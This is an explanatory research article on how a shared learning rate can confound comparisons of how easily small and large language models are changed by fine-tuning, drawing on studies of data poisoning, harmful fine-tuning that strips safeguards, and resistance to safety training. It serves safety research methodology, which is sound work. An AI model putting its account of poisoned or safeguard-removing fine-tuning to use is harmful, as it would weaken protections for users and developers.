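# Fixed learning rates as a confound when comparing how easily small and large language models are changed by fine-tuning

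## How one learning rate can create a false difference between model sizes

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model after pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or do a particular job. Fine-tuning can also undo safeguards, because a small share of harmful examples in the data is often enough to produce harmful behavior.

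Safety researchers want to know whether fine-tuning changes large models more easily than small ones. A common test is to train models of several sizes on the same data with the same settings, then compare how they behave. One of these settings is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves a model's weights (its adjustable numbers). A test that uses the same learning rate for every size is a fixed-rate comparison. The same rate can be a stronger treatment for one size than for another. If it is, the learning rate is a confound, because the difference in treatment strength could account for some or all of the result.

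### Loss, training steps and Adam

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss measures how poor those predictions are. If it gave the actual next token probability p, the loss for that token is −ln p. Researchers average this over many tokens and measure it in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A probability of one half gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which equals one bit. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a set of fine-tuning experiments from an AI company, puts the usual loss on language-model datasets at around that level. Small differences matter, since lowering the average loss by 0.1 nats raises the typical probability of the right token by about a tenth.

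At each training step, the software runs the model on a small batch of examples and computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. An optimizer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. In plain gradient descent, each weight moves by the learning rate times its gradient, so a weight with a gradient a hundred times larger moves a hundred times further.

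Most language-model training instead uses Adam, an optimizer that Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014), or a close variant of it. For each weight Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and a running average of the squared gradient, v. After correcting both for having started at zero, it makes this change:

change in weight = −(learning rate) × m / (√v + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient stays constant, m equals the gradient and √v equals its absolute value, so the fraction is 1 or −1 and the weight moves by the learning rate, whether the gradient is 0.001 or 10. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m shrinks toward zero while √v does not, and the weight moves less. Kingma and Ba showed that the learning rate approximately bounds how far each weight moves in a step, except where gradients are extremely sparse. At a constant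 rate of 0.0001 (written 1e-4), a weight can therefore move about 0.1 at most in 1,000 steps. In practice, a schedule usually lowers the rate during training, and the rate given in a paper is normally the peak.

That bound applies to the weights, but the model's behavior depends on its outputs. The effective update of a step is how much it changes the model's outputs or its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text). A wider model computes each activation by summing more products of weights and earlier activations, so moving every weight by the same amount can change the result more. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide to comparing machine-learning models for particle physics, concludes that one learning rate produces different effective updates at different widths and depths. Rules such as maximal-update parameterization (µP) are designed to cancel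 the dependence on width.

For a given model, dataset and length of training, the optimal learning rate is the one that gives the lowest loss. The stability ceiling is a higher rate, beyond which training diverges or leaves the model worse than it was before training. If either value changes with model size, a shared rate can be near the optimum for a small model and close to the ceiling for a large one.

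### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and width

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the pretrained model. That is expensive for large models, since each new task produces another complete set of weights to store. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method that much safety research now uses. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a weight matrix W and trains an addition to it:

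W + (α/r) × BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is small. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 16, B and A together have 131,072 entries, less than 1% of W's 16.8 million. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the addition to W is zero at first and the model begins exactly as pretraining left it.

In LoRA, the number α scales the update added to the model's weights. Hu and colleagues observed that, under Adam and with a suitably scaled initialization, tuning α does roughly the same thing as tuning the learning rate. Two LoRA experiments can therefore report the same learning rate but have different effective rates because their values of α differ. Readers also can't directly compare a LoRA rate with a rate for full fine-tuning, because Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was about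 ten times higher.

Claims about model size nearly always refer to parameter count, the total number of weights. But the argument about learning rates mostly concerns width, also called hidden size, the number of entries in the vector that a transformer (the standard language-model design) passes from layer to layer. Width is only loosely tied to parameter count. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on its open-weight family, parameter count increases fiftyfold from the smallest model to the largest, from 8 billion to 405 billion, but width only quadruples, from 4,096 to 16,384. Much of the remaining growth comes from additional layers.

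The Llama developers also lowered the peak pretraining learning rate as model size increased, from 3e-4 for the 8-billion-parameter model to 1.5e-4 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 8e-5 for the largest. The rate fell almost in inverse proportion to width, since width times rate is about 1.2, 1.2 and 1.3 for the three models. The same proportion may not hold for fine-tuning, which starts from weights that already work and usually lasts a much shorter time.

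Models with very different parameter counts can have the same width. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) uses the Qwen3 family, in which the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models both have a width of 5,120. The 30.5-billion model has a width of only 2,048, the same as the 1.7-billion model. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that each token passes through only a few of its many sub-networks. If width alone determined the effective update, the same learning rate would give the 14-billion and 32-billion models the same effective update.

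### Two claims about larger models

Researchers have made two claims about how model size affects susceptibility, meaning how much a safety-relevant behavior changes under a stated amount of fine-tuning. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues trained 24 models at a single learning rate of 5e-5 and concluded in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) that larger models absorb harmful fine-tuning more readily. The second claim is that larger models resist safety fine-tuning more. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues offered evidence for this, finding that the pull back toward pretrained behavior strengthens with size. Large models therefore look easier to change under the first claim but harder to change under the second, at least in the direction that developers want.

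Both claims matter because the models that worry people most are larger than the ones in most of these experiments. Thinking Machines says the leading models of 2025 have more than a trillion parameters, while the largest model Bowen and colleagues compared had 72 billion. If the first claim holds at that scale, the same amount of bad data will do more damage to each new generation, and companies that let customers fine-tune their models will need stricter screening. If the second holds, safety training that works on current models may fail or wear off in later ones. Ji and colleagues add that releasing model weights openly becomes riskier if further training can cheaply reverse a model's safety training. Both claims could also be true, and Bowen and colleagues warn that hidden harmful behavior would then become easier to insert and harder to remove.

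The framework in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) shows how much a biased trend could distort such forecasts. It assumes that the effort needed to hold a risk at a fixed level grows as N^a, where N is model size, and that developers' budgets grow in proportion to N. The effort takes up a shrinking share of the budget if a is below 1, but eventually exceeds the budget if a is above 1. For a hundredfold increase in size, an exponent of 0.9 multiplies the effort by 63, while an exponent of 1.1 multiplies it by 158. An error of 0.2 in the exponent would be easy to make with few data points, and most of the published comparisons Canale surveyed cover only two to five sizes within one family.

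Published results conflict on how model size affects fine-tuning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the severity of emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of poisoned fine-tuning on 12 models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, shows no consistent relationship with size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that earlier poisoning lasted better in the smaller of two small models. After the same instruction tuning, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, while a 1.3-billion-parameter model kept under 15%. Differences in learning rate may explain some of this disagreement, as may differences in data, model family and the behavior tested.

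A shared learning rate that acts more strongly on larger models would bias the two claims differently. It would exaggerate the first, because harmful training would have a stronger effect on the larger model. Its effect on the second depends on what the experiment measures. If the experiment measures how much safety training changes a model, the shared rate would tend to hide the second claim, because safety training would also have a stronger effect on the larger model. If it measures how quickly later harmful training undoes the safety training, the stronger effect of that later training would make the larger model's safety look less durable.

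### An invented example with two curves

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a small model and a large model on the same harmful data and then counts the share of test prompts that each answers harmfully. The following numbers are invented. For both models the harmful-response rate is

1 / (1 + (h / learning rate)²)

where h is the learning rate at which half the responses are harmful. The small model has h = 2e-4 and the large model has h = 1e-4.

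| Learning rate | Small model | Large model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-5 for both | 0.2% | 1% | under 1 point |
| 1e-4 for both | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| 1e-3 for both | 96% | 99% | 3 points |
| Each at its own h | 50% | 50% | none |

A researcher who chose a learning rate of 1e-4 would report that the large model is far more susceptible. One who chose 1e-3 would see two models with almost no safeguards left and might conclude that size hardly matters. At 1e-5, the large model gives four times as many harmful responses, but the difference is less than one percentage point, so the conclusion depends on whether the researcher reports the ratio or the difference. The gap is widest at about 1.4e-4, where the small model scores 33% and the large one 67%.

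The models are the same in all these experiments. The formula depends only on the ratio of h to the learning rate, so the large model at any rate behaves exactly like the small model at twice that rate. On a logarithmic learning-rate axis, the two curves have the same shape, but the large model's is shifted left by a factor of two. Testing both models at the same rate therefore compares different points on that shape, and the size of the gap depends on how steep the curves are there.

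Whether the gap is false depends on why the curve moved. Suppose the large model also needs only half the learning rate to learn harmless skills. At the same rate, each step then changes it about twice as much as the small model, whatever the data contain, and the 30-point gap reflects stronger training. But if both models learn harmless skills best at the same rate, the shift is specific to harmful data, and the large model is more susceptible to it. Harmful-response rates alone are not enough to distinguish these cases. The researcher needs another measure of how strongly training affected each model. A scale-adjusted comparison accounts for this by choosing learning rates for each size relative to its own optimum or response.

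A fixed rate can also hide a difference. Suppose each step still has twice the effect on the large model, but both models have h = 2e-4 for harmful responses. They then score the same at every shared rate. Training the small model at 2e-4 and the large model at 1e-4 equalizes the strength of training, and the small model scores 50% while the large model scores 20%. The large model is more robust, but comparing the two at any shared rate would not show this.

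How far this example applies to real experiments depends on whether the curve shifts with model size in fine-tuning, and whether any shift is big enough to explain the published trends. The pretraining rates for Llama 3 suggest that the curve might shift, but O'Neill and colleagues found that the best LoRA rate stayed at 1e-3 for models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. In the same experiments, a rate of 3e-3 destabilized mainly the larger models, so the highest stable rate may change with size even where the best rate does not. In the invented example, a factor of two changed the result by as much as 33 points or by less than one, so judging whether a shift explains the published trends requires knowing both its size and where on the curve each study's rate fell.

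## Theory: why the same rate changes a wider network more

In the invented example, the large model needed half the small model's learning rate for the same effect. In theory, a wider model should need a lower rate because its layers sum more inputs. The arithmetic for a single neuron shows how large the difference could be.

### One neuron and one Adam step

A neuron in a hidden layer (any layer between the first and the last) receives n numbers from the layer before it, where n is the width. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

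h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ

The total h is the neuron's pre-activation, which the network usually passes through a simple nonlinear function. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every input x is either 1 or −1. Real activations take many values, but that changes the results below only by a constant factor.

Before training, the weights are random, with a typical size of 1/√n. About half the terms in the sum are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. A sum of n terms with random signs grows like √n rather than n, so the typical size of h is √n × 1/√n, or 1. This choice of initial weights keeps pre-activations at about the same size in narrow and wide networks.

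One step of Adam then moves each weight by about the learning rate η, either up or down. The pre-activation changes by

Δh = Δw₁x₁ + Δw₂x₂ + ... + Δwₙxₙ

where every term is either η or −η. If each weight moves in the direction of its input's sign, all n terms are positive and the change is η × n. The update is then aligned with the input. (If every weight moves the opposite way, the change has the same size but is negative.) If the moves have nothing to do with the signs of the inputs, most of the terms cancel and the change is only about η × √n. At a learning rate of 1e-4, the two cases give very different numbers:

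| Width n | Change in h if aligned (η × n) | Change in h if not aligned (η × √n) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.20 | 0.0045 |
| 8,192 | 0.82 | 0.0091 |

At a fixed learning rate, quadrupling the width multiplies the change in h by four in the aligned case and by two in the other, so the wider network gets a stronger treatment. Since h has a typical size of 1, a single aligned step at width 8,192 would change it by most of its own size. To get the same change at every width, a researcher would have to divide the rate by n in the aligned case and by √n in the other.

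Some alignment is likely because the gradient for each weight is its input x times the rate at which the loss changes with h, and that rate is the same for all n of the neuron's weights. On the first training step, Adam moves each weight by η against the sign of its gradient. If that step uses a single example, every term in Δh has the same sign, so the update is fully aligned with that example.

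On a different example, the alignment is only partial. Suppose the new inputs match the sign of the old ones in 55% of positions and have the opposite sign in 45%. The net agreement is 10%, so the change is about 0.1 × η × n, or 0.08 at width 8,192 and a rate of 1e-4. That is still nine times the unaligned value. The aligned part exceeds the unaligned part when the net agreement is above 1/√n, which is 2.2% at width 2,048 and 1.1% at width 8,192. In a wide network, even a weak resemblance between examples therefore makes the change grow with n.

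### Standard parameterization and µP

Some layers don't add up n inputs. The embedding layer is a table with one row of n numbers for each token, and the model just looks up the token's row. An Adam step moves each number in that row by about η, whatever the width. The same is true of the adjustable weights in normalization layers, which rescale each entry of a vector separately. The output layer does sum over the width when it turns the final vector of n numbers into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

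A parameterization is a set of rules for how the initial weights, learning rates and any fixed multipliers depend on width. Standard parameterization adjusts only the initial weights and uses one learning rate everywhere. Maximal-update parameterization, or µP, also adjusts the learning rates, so that activations change by a similar amount at every width. Yang and Hu introduced it in 2021 for plain gradient descent, and *Tensor Programs V* (2022) extended it to Adam. The table below gives both sets of rules for Adam without constant factors, so a variance of 1 means that the size of the initial weights does not depend on width.

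| Layer | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, µP | Adam rate, standard | Adam rate, µP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 1 | η | η |
| Hidden | 1/n | 1/n | η | η/n |
| Output | 1/n | 1/n² | η | η/n |
| Normalization weights | – | – | η | η |

The µP learning rates for hidden and output layers follow from the aligned case above, since η/n times n is the same at every width. µP also gives the output layer a smaller initial variance to control a second kind of alignment. Training changes the activations that reach the output layer, and those changes may align with the layer's initial weights, because the gradients that caused them passed through the same weights. Under standard parameterization these weights have a typical size of 1/√n, so n aligned terms would add up to √n and the logits would grow with width. Under µP their typical size is 1/n, so the total stays near 1.

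µP also changes attention, the part of a transformer that compares tokens with one another. Each attention head compares two vectors of d numbers, a query and a key, by multiplying them entry by entry and summing. Standard practice divides the result by √d, which suits unrelated vectors. µP divides it by d, on the expectation that queries and keys become aligned during training.

*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the derivation of µP: the number of training steps stays finite as the width goes to infinity, updates are fully aligned with the activations they act on, and the dataset stays the same size as the network grows. None of these describes ordinary pretraining well, because the number of steps is much larger than the network's width, measured alignment is incomplete, and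 developers usually train larger models on more data.

The table also shows that "the same learning rate" is ambiguous unless the parameterization is known. Users of µP choose a base width and a base rate, then scale the rate for other widths. Suppose the base width is 2,048 and the base rate is 1e-4. In a model of width 8,192, µP gives the hidden layers a rate of 2.5e-5, and an aligned step changes a pre-activation by 0.20, as in the smaller model. A paper using µP could correctly report a learning rate of 1e-4 for both models. Under standard parameterization, with the same reported rate, a step would be four times as strong in the hidden layers of the wider model.

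Moving a scaling constant within the network's setup can also change the learning rate's value without changing the training. In neural tangent parameterization, a common alternative to the standard setup, the stored weights have a typical size of 1 and the network multiplies the layer's output by 1/√n. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, show that the two setups are equivalent if the learning rate is rescaled. Under Adam, a hidden layer needs a rate √n times higher in the neural tangent setup. At a width of 4,096, a rate of 1e-4 in the standard setup is therefore equivalent to 6.4e-3 in the neural tangent one, apart from rounding and the small constant ε. Papers also define the standard parameterization differently. Kalra and Barkeshli include a factor of 1/n in their definition, so their "constant" standard rate falls with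 width.

Standard parameterization is the default in common deep-learning frameworks, so a researcher who loads a model and sets a single learning rate is normally using it. The theory so far is about networks that start from random weights. Whether it carries over to pretrained models and LoRA is a separate question.

### Measuring alignment

How fast the best rate should fall with width depends on whether real updates are closer to the aligned or the unaligned case. Everett and colleagues measured this in transformers trained from scratch. For each layer, they compared the size of the output with the sizes of the weights and input, and expressed the ratio as a power of n, where an exponent of 0.5 means no alignment and 1 means full alignment.

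In models with 1.9 billion parameters and a width of 4,096, the measured power started at 0.5, as expected for random weights, and then changed a lot during training. It never exceeded 0.8 in the feed-forward layers, which make up most of a transformer's hidden weights. In the output layer, it peaked between 0.7 and 0.8 under standard parameterization and above 0.9 under µP. The researchers concluded that the assumption of full alignment may be too cautious, so wide models might tolerate higher learning rates than µP sets.

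Haas, Bordt and colleagues object in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (NeurIPS 2025) that this measurement combines a layer's initial random weights with the updates accumulated during training. The random weights have no reason to align with the input, so including them can hide strong alignment in the updates. They measured the updates separately, comparing how much an update changed the layer's output with the most it could have changed the output for any input of the same size. Alignment often fell during training, but by about the same amount at every width, even after about 2,000 batches. Incomplete alignment would then weaken every step without changing how the step's strength depends on width.

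Another experiment by Everett and colleagues also supports alignment. They scaled each layer's rate by the rule for full alignment, then searched for the best overall rate at each width. If the rule is right, that rate should be the same at every width. It was nearly constant, changing as width to the power −0.05 under standard parameterization and −0.06 under µP. When they used the rule for no alignment, the best overall rate still had to fall as width to the power −0.58 to −0.69. The no-alignment rule omits a factor of 1/√n that the full-alignment rule includes, so one would expect a leftover power of about −0.5 if updates were aligned. However, the loss was slightly lower with the no-alignment rule in three of the four parameterizations they tested, so the evidence for alignment is more useful for predicting how the best rate changes with width than for choosing the rule that gives the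 lowest loss.

### How the best rate moves in training from scratch

The theory predicts that the best learning rate falls as networks get wider under standard parameterization but stays the same under µP. *Tensor Programs V* reports early tests of both predictions. The first used a small image classifier trained with plain gradient descent at widths from 256 to 8,192. Under standard parameterization, the best rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten, and the widest network performed very badly or diverged at the narrowest network's best rate. Under µP, the best rate was stable. Transformers trained with Adam on a small text dataset showed the same contrast.

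This stability allows learning-rate transfer, in which the rate is tuned on a small model and reused on a large one. The best-known demonstration is in *Tensor Programs V*, which tuned a 40-million-parameter model and copied its settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter one. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the pretraining.

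Everett and colleagues trained tens of thousands of transformers at 14 widths, from 128 to 16,384, the largest with 26.8 billion parameters. Standard parameterization transferred across widths as well as µP once each type of layer had its own learning rate, scaled according to theory. This contradicts the argument in *Tensor Programs V* that only µP allows such transfer. Standard parameterization also reached a lower loss than µP. At the largest size, its loss was 2.625 with a single tuned rate for all layers and 2.576 with separately scaled rates. With further tuning of each layer type's rate, standard parameterization reached 2.572 and µP 2.599. So the useful part of µP seems to be its learning rates, while its smaller initial weights in the output layer add little.

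Kalra and Barkeshli started from the version of standard parameterization in which every layer's rate falls as 1/n. They identified four differences from µP: the embedding rate, the normalization rate, the initial output weights and the scaling of attention. They tested all 16 combinations. Raising the embedding rate alone made standard parameterization transfer about as well as µP, and lowering it in µP brought back the instabilities of standard parameterization. The hidden layers need a lower rate as the network gets wider, but the embedding layer does not, so no single rate suits both at every width.

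#### A proof for a simplified network

*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2026) gives the first proof that µP keeps the best learning rate stable. Earlier evidence came from experiments and informal arguments. The proof covers networks without nonlinear functions, trained with plain gradient descent on a squared-error loss. These networks have L trainable hidden layers of width n between fixed first and last layers.

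After one step, the network's output is a polynomial in the learning rate:

output = initial output + φ₁η + φ₂η² + ... + φ_L η^L

Under µP, the coefficient φ₁ converges to a fixed value as n grows, while φ₂ and all later coefficients shrink to zero. The loss is the squared difference between output and target, so in the limit it becomes a parabola in η whose minimum is at a fixed positive learning rate. The best rate at width n differs from that value by an amount of order 1/√n. Hayou extends the result from one step to any fixed number of steps.

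For plain gradient descent in this network, µP and standard parameterization differ only in the initial variance of the last layer, which is 1/n² under µP and 1/n under the standard rules. The larger weights under the standard rules make φ₁ grow in proportion to n, so the same learning rate moves the output n times as far, and the best rate shrinks toward zero as n grows. This result confirms the basic argument in a case simple enough to analyze fully. It does not cover Adam, attention, normalization or the cross-entropy loss (−ln p) that language models use, and it does not give the actual numbers at a width of a few thousand.

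#### Why wide models tolerate larger rates than theory predicted

How the learning rate should scale with a network's width, n, depends heavily on the loss function. Earlier theory implied that under standard parameterization with plain gradient descent, training becomes unstable unless the rate falls at least as fast as 1/n. In practice, the best rate often falls more slowly, at around 1/√n. Haas and colleagues explain this difference for networks trained with cross-entropy loss.

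Their explanation starts from the fact that layers reach their limits at different rates. Under plain gradient descent, the output layer's logits stay bounded only if the rate falls as 1/n, but hidden layers stay stable if it falls as 1/√n. With a squared-error loss, growing logits produce growing errors, which feed back into every layer and wreck training. Cross-entropy first converts the logits into probabilities, and its error signal is the difference between those probabilities and the right answer, which can't exceed 1 in size. The logits can therefore keep growing with width while the rest of the network trains normally. Haas and colleagues prove that there are three regimes when the rate scales as n to the power −a:

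- If a is at least 1, everything stays bounded, but the hidden layers change less and less as the network gets wider.
- If a is at least 1/2 and below 1, the logits grow without limit, but activations and gradients stay bounded. At exactly 1/2, hidden layers change by the same amount at every width.
- If a is below 1/2, activations and gradients also blow up.

The proof covers plain gradient descent in networks of simple fully connected layers. For transformers trained with Adam, the power of −1/2 comes from experiments. The researchers trained GPT-style models up to a width of 4,096, or 1.4 billion parameters, and found that both the best rate and the highest stable rate fell at roughly 1/√n. When they removed the trainable weights from the normalization layers, the power moved toward −1, the value the theory predicts for hidden layers under Adam. They suggest that normalization weights,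 which can be trained at the same rate at any width, help stabilize training at higher rates. Nearly all modern language models have such weights.

#### Measured powers

*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how the best learning rate for Adam changes with width. It studies models that combine transformer blocks with state-space blocks, another way of processing sequences, and includes pure transformers for comparison. For the pure transformer under standard parameterization, the best rate was 0.003 at width 256, 0.001 at width 512 and 0.0003 at width 1,024. Under µP it was 1.0 at all three widths, but the code divides that number by the width in hidden layers, which gives 0.0039 at width 256 and 0.00098 at width 1,024. The standard rate fell tenfold for a fourfold increase in width, faster than even full alignment predicts.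 However, the rates tested were about a factor of three apart, so the true fall could have been as small as threefold.

Under standard parameterization, the highest stable learning rate also fell as width increased. Across the combinations of blocks that Seo and colleagues tested, it was between 0.3 and 1 at width 128 and between 0.03 and 0.1 at width 2,048. They also found that, on 500 million tokens of educational web text, using the small model's best rate on the wide model without retuning raised its loss by 1.1% to 8.7%, depending on the architecture.

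At larger scales, researchers usually fit the best rate to the parameter count. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a paper about removing dangerous knowledge from models, set their peak rates with a fitted formula:

peak rate = 0.311 × N^(−0.308)

As the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters (N), the learning rate fell by a factor of four, from 1.3e-3 to 3.2e-4. Their width grew eightfold over the same range, from 384 to 3,072, so the learning rate fell roughly in proportion to width to the power −0.7.

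This isn't a clean measurement of the effect of size, because other things changed as well. The largest model trained on about a hundred times as many tokens as the smallest, with batches 38 times as large, and it had 47 layers instead of 6. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, separated size from data by varying both with the batch size fixed. For mixture-of-experts models they obtained

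best rate = 38.46 × N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

where D is the number of training tokens. With the data held constant, a hundredfold increase in size lowers the best rate by a factor of 2.8. If the data also grow a hundredfold, the factor is 14. Larger batches usually allow higher rates, which probably explains part of the difference from the factor of four that Roland and colleagues used.

Zhou and colleagues kept the ratio of width to depth the same across their models, so parameter count grew roughly as the cube of the width. Their exponent of −0.22 for parameters therefore corresponds to about −0.7 for width. The table also gives the other results as exponents for width, along with one for the Llama 3 pretraining rates, which Meta's developers chose but did not present as measured optima.

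| Models | Widths | Fall in rate | Approximate power of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, plain gradient descent (*Tensor Programs V*) | 256 to 8,192 | about 10-fold | −0.7 |
| Pure transformer, Adam (Seo and colleagues) | 256 to 1,024 | 10-fold, coarse grid | −1.7 |
| GPT-style models, Adam (Haas and colleagues) | up to 4,096 | – | −0.5 |
| Transformers, more data at larger sizes (Roland and colleagues) | 384 to 3,072 | 4-fold | −0.7 |
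| Llama 3 | 4,096 to 16,384 | 3.8-fold | −1.0 |

Apart from the coarse result for the pure transformer, the powers lie between −0.5 and −1, the same range as in the two single-neuron cases. This roughly limits how much of a size trend width could explain. The 70-billion Llama 3 model is twice as wide as the 8-billion one. If fine-tuning behaved like training from scratch, the larger model's best learning rate would be lower by a factor of 1.4 to 2, and the factor of two in the invented example is the top of that range. Between the 8-billion and 405-billion models, the factor would be 2 to 4. These factors are small compared with the differences in parameter count.

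### Where the predictions fail

#### Training length and weight decay

A rate that transfers across widths may still be wrong for a longer run. In the formula from Zhou and colleagues, ten times as much data lowers the best rate by a factor of 2.2, compared with 1.7 for ten times as many parameters. Everett and colleagues found that when larger models train for longer, as they usually do in practice, the rate probably has to fall more steeply with width than when all models train for the same number of steps. *Tensor Programs V* does report transfer across training times, but as an experimental finding without a theoretical justification.

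Weight decay causes a related problem. AdamW, the version of Adam that most developers use, shrinks every weight at each step by multiplying it by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) shows that with this decay, learning rates transfer poorly under µP on longer runs. They transfer well with independent weight decay, which multiplies the weights by 1 − λ, so lowering the learning rate does not weaken the decay. The experiments used Llama-style models of up to a billion parameters, pretrained on 20 billion tokens.

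A rough calculation shows why the form of decay matters. If successive updates to a weight have unrelated signs, its squared size grows by about η² per step, while decay removes about 2ηλ times the squared size. The two balance when the squared size is η/(2λ), which makes each update √(2ηλ) times as large as the weight. If µP divides η by four, the relative size of the updates is halved. With independent decay, the relative size is √(2λ), which doesn't depend on η. Over a long run, independent decay therefore cancels µP's reduction, and the experiments show that transfer works better when it does. This suggests that the correction for width is right early in training but too strong later.

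The balance takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to develop. At a learning rate of 1e-4 and a typical λ of 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. Seo and colleagues found that removing weight decay changed the loss by at most 0.4%, but they point out that their test lasted only 2,000 steps, too short for the effect to appear. Most fine-tuning runs are also short compared with 1/(ηλ), so weight decay is unlikely to cancel a difference between widths in them.

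#### Depth

Larger models usually have more layers as well as wider ones, and µP in its original form corrects only for width. In Hayou's proof, the best rate after one step is inversely proportional to the number of trainable layers, because every layer's change adds to the change in the output. Transformers are different because each block adds its result to a running total instead of replacing it. Seo and colleagues found the same best rate under µP at depths from 4 to 32 blocks, at a fixed width of 512. Other researchers, including Zhou and colleagues, rescale each block's contribution as depth increases. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about whether rates transfer across depth at all. The best rate could therefore still differ between two models of equal width, such as the 14-billion and 32-billion Qwen3 models, but there is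 no agreed theoretical estimate of the difference.

#### Newer architectures

Some recent changes to transformers seem to reduce the effect of width. Zhou and colleagues trained models based on Qwen3's design, which normalizes queries and keys before comparing them. They didn't find the growth in attention scores and logits with width that *Tensor Programs V* describes under standard parameterization. When they left this normalization out of the calculation of the attention scores, the scores did grow with width.

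Zhou and colleagues also compared two ways of setting the learning rate for models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. They either used µP to transfer settings from a 2-billion-parameter model or used a single rate from their fitted formula. The single rate gave better results at both sizes. After its final training phase, the 4-billion model scored 43.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with the single rate and 42.2% with µP. Searching for separate rates for the embedding, hidden and output layers brought almost no further improvement. This conflicts with Kalra and Barkeshli's finding that the embedding rate is important, possibly because their standard rate falls as 1/n in every layer, while Zhou and colleagues' tuned rate falls more slowly and leaves the embedding layer with a higher rate.

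Even in these models, the best rate fell as size increased. Normalizing queries and keys prevents one kind of instability, but wider hidden layers still add up more inputs. For safety studies that use Qwen3 models, the theory still predicts that the best rate will shift with size, though a shared rate may be less likely to make the largest model unstable than it would be with older designs.

#### Double descent

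All the results so far concern training loss, or test loss in settings where the two rise and fall together. The two can diverge when a model is large enough to memorize its training data. As model size increases, test error sometimes falls, rises near the point where the model can just fit every training example, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. *Learning Rates Do Not Transfer Across Double Descent* (Kalra and Barkeshli, ICML 2026) reports that the best learning rate for test performance changes sharply across this transition, even under µP. The best rate is fairly stable among models too small to fit the data, and among models much larger than they need to be to fit it. Weight decay and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training examples) each made the best rate transfer more reliably across model sizes.

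Fine-tuning datasets in safety research are often small, and billion-parameter models can probably memorize most of them. If so, the usual comparisons only include models past the transition, where the best learning rate is fairly stable. A study that includes very small models or uses a large fine-tuning set could have models on both sides of the transition. The best rate might then jump between two neighboring sizes for a reason unrelated to width.

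## Theory for fine-tuning: pretrained weights and LoRA adapters

A researcher who fine-tunes a downloaded model starts from a checkpoint, the weights saved from someone else's pretraining run, rather than from random weights. Some of the theory about width doesn't apply in that case, but the arithmetic about the size of an update mostly does.

### Why µP can't be switched on for a checkpoint

Researchers normally use µP to transfer a learning rate from a narrow version of a model to a wide one. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, point out that this is impossible after pretraining, because a checkpoint's width is fixed. The smaller models in the same family are not narrow copies of the larger ones, since each comes from its own pretraining run, often with a different number of layers and a different learning rate.

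µP's rules for initial weights don't help either, since the weights are already trained and their distribution depends on a run that the researcher didn't observe. Changing the architecture to match µP would damage the model. With attention heads of size 128, for example, dividing the attention scores by 128 instead of √128 would make every score about 11 times smaller than the ones the model learned to use. A constant multiplier could cancel the change, but then the model would be the same as before. *Tensor Programs V* explains that µP and standard parameterization can be identical at any one width, apart from constants. They differ in what they prescribe when the width changes, so µP is a rule for a family of models and not a property that a researcher can add to one of them.

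The argument about updates doesn't involve the pretrained weights. In full fine-tuning, an Adam step aligned with the inputs still changes a pre-activation by about η × n, where η is the learning rate and n is the width, because normalization layers keep the inputs at a similar size in narrow and wide models. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) also derives that, in full fine-tuning of one linear layer, the learning rate must fall as 1/n to keep the change constant. The derivation assumes that inputs and gradients have a similar size at every width, and it replaces Adam with a simpler optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient.

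This rule predicts how far an output moves, but not how far it should move. A larger pretrained model may already predict the fine-tuning data better and so need a smaller change. *Tensor Programs V* also warns that transferring settings may not be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets, where the lowest training loss doesn't always give the lowest test loss.

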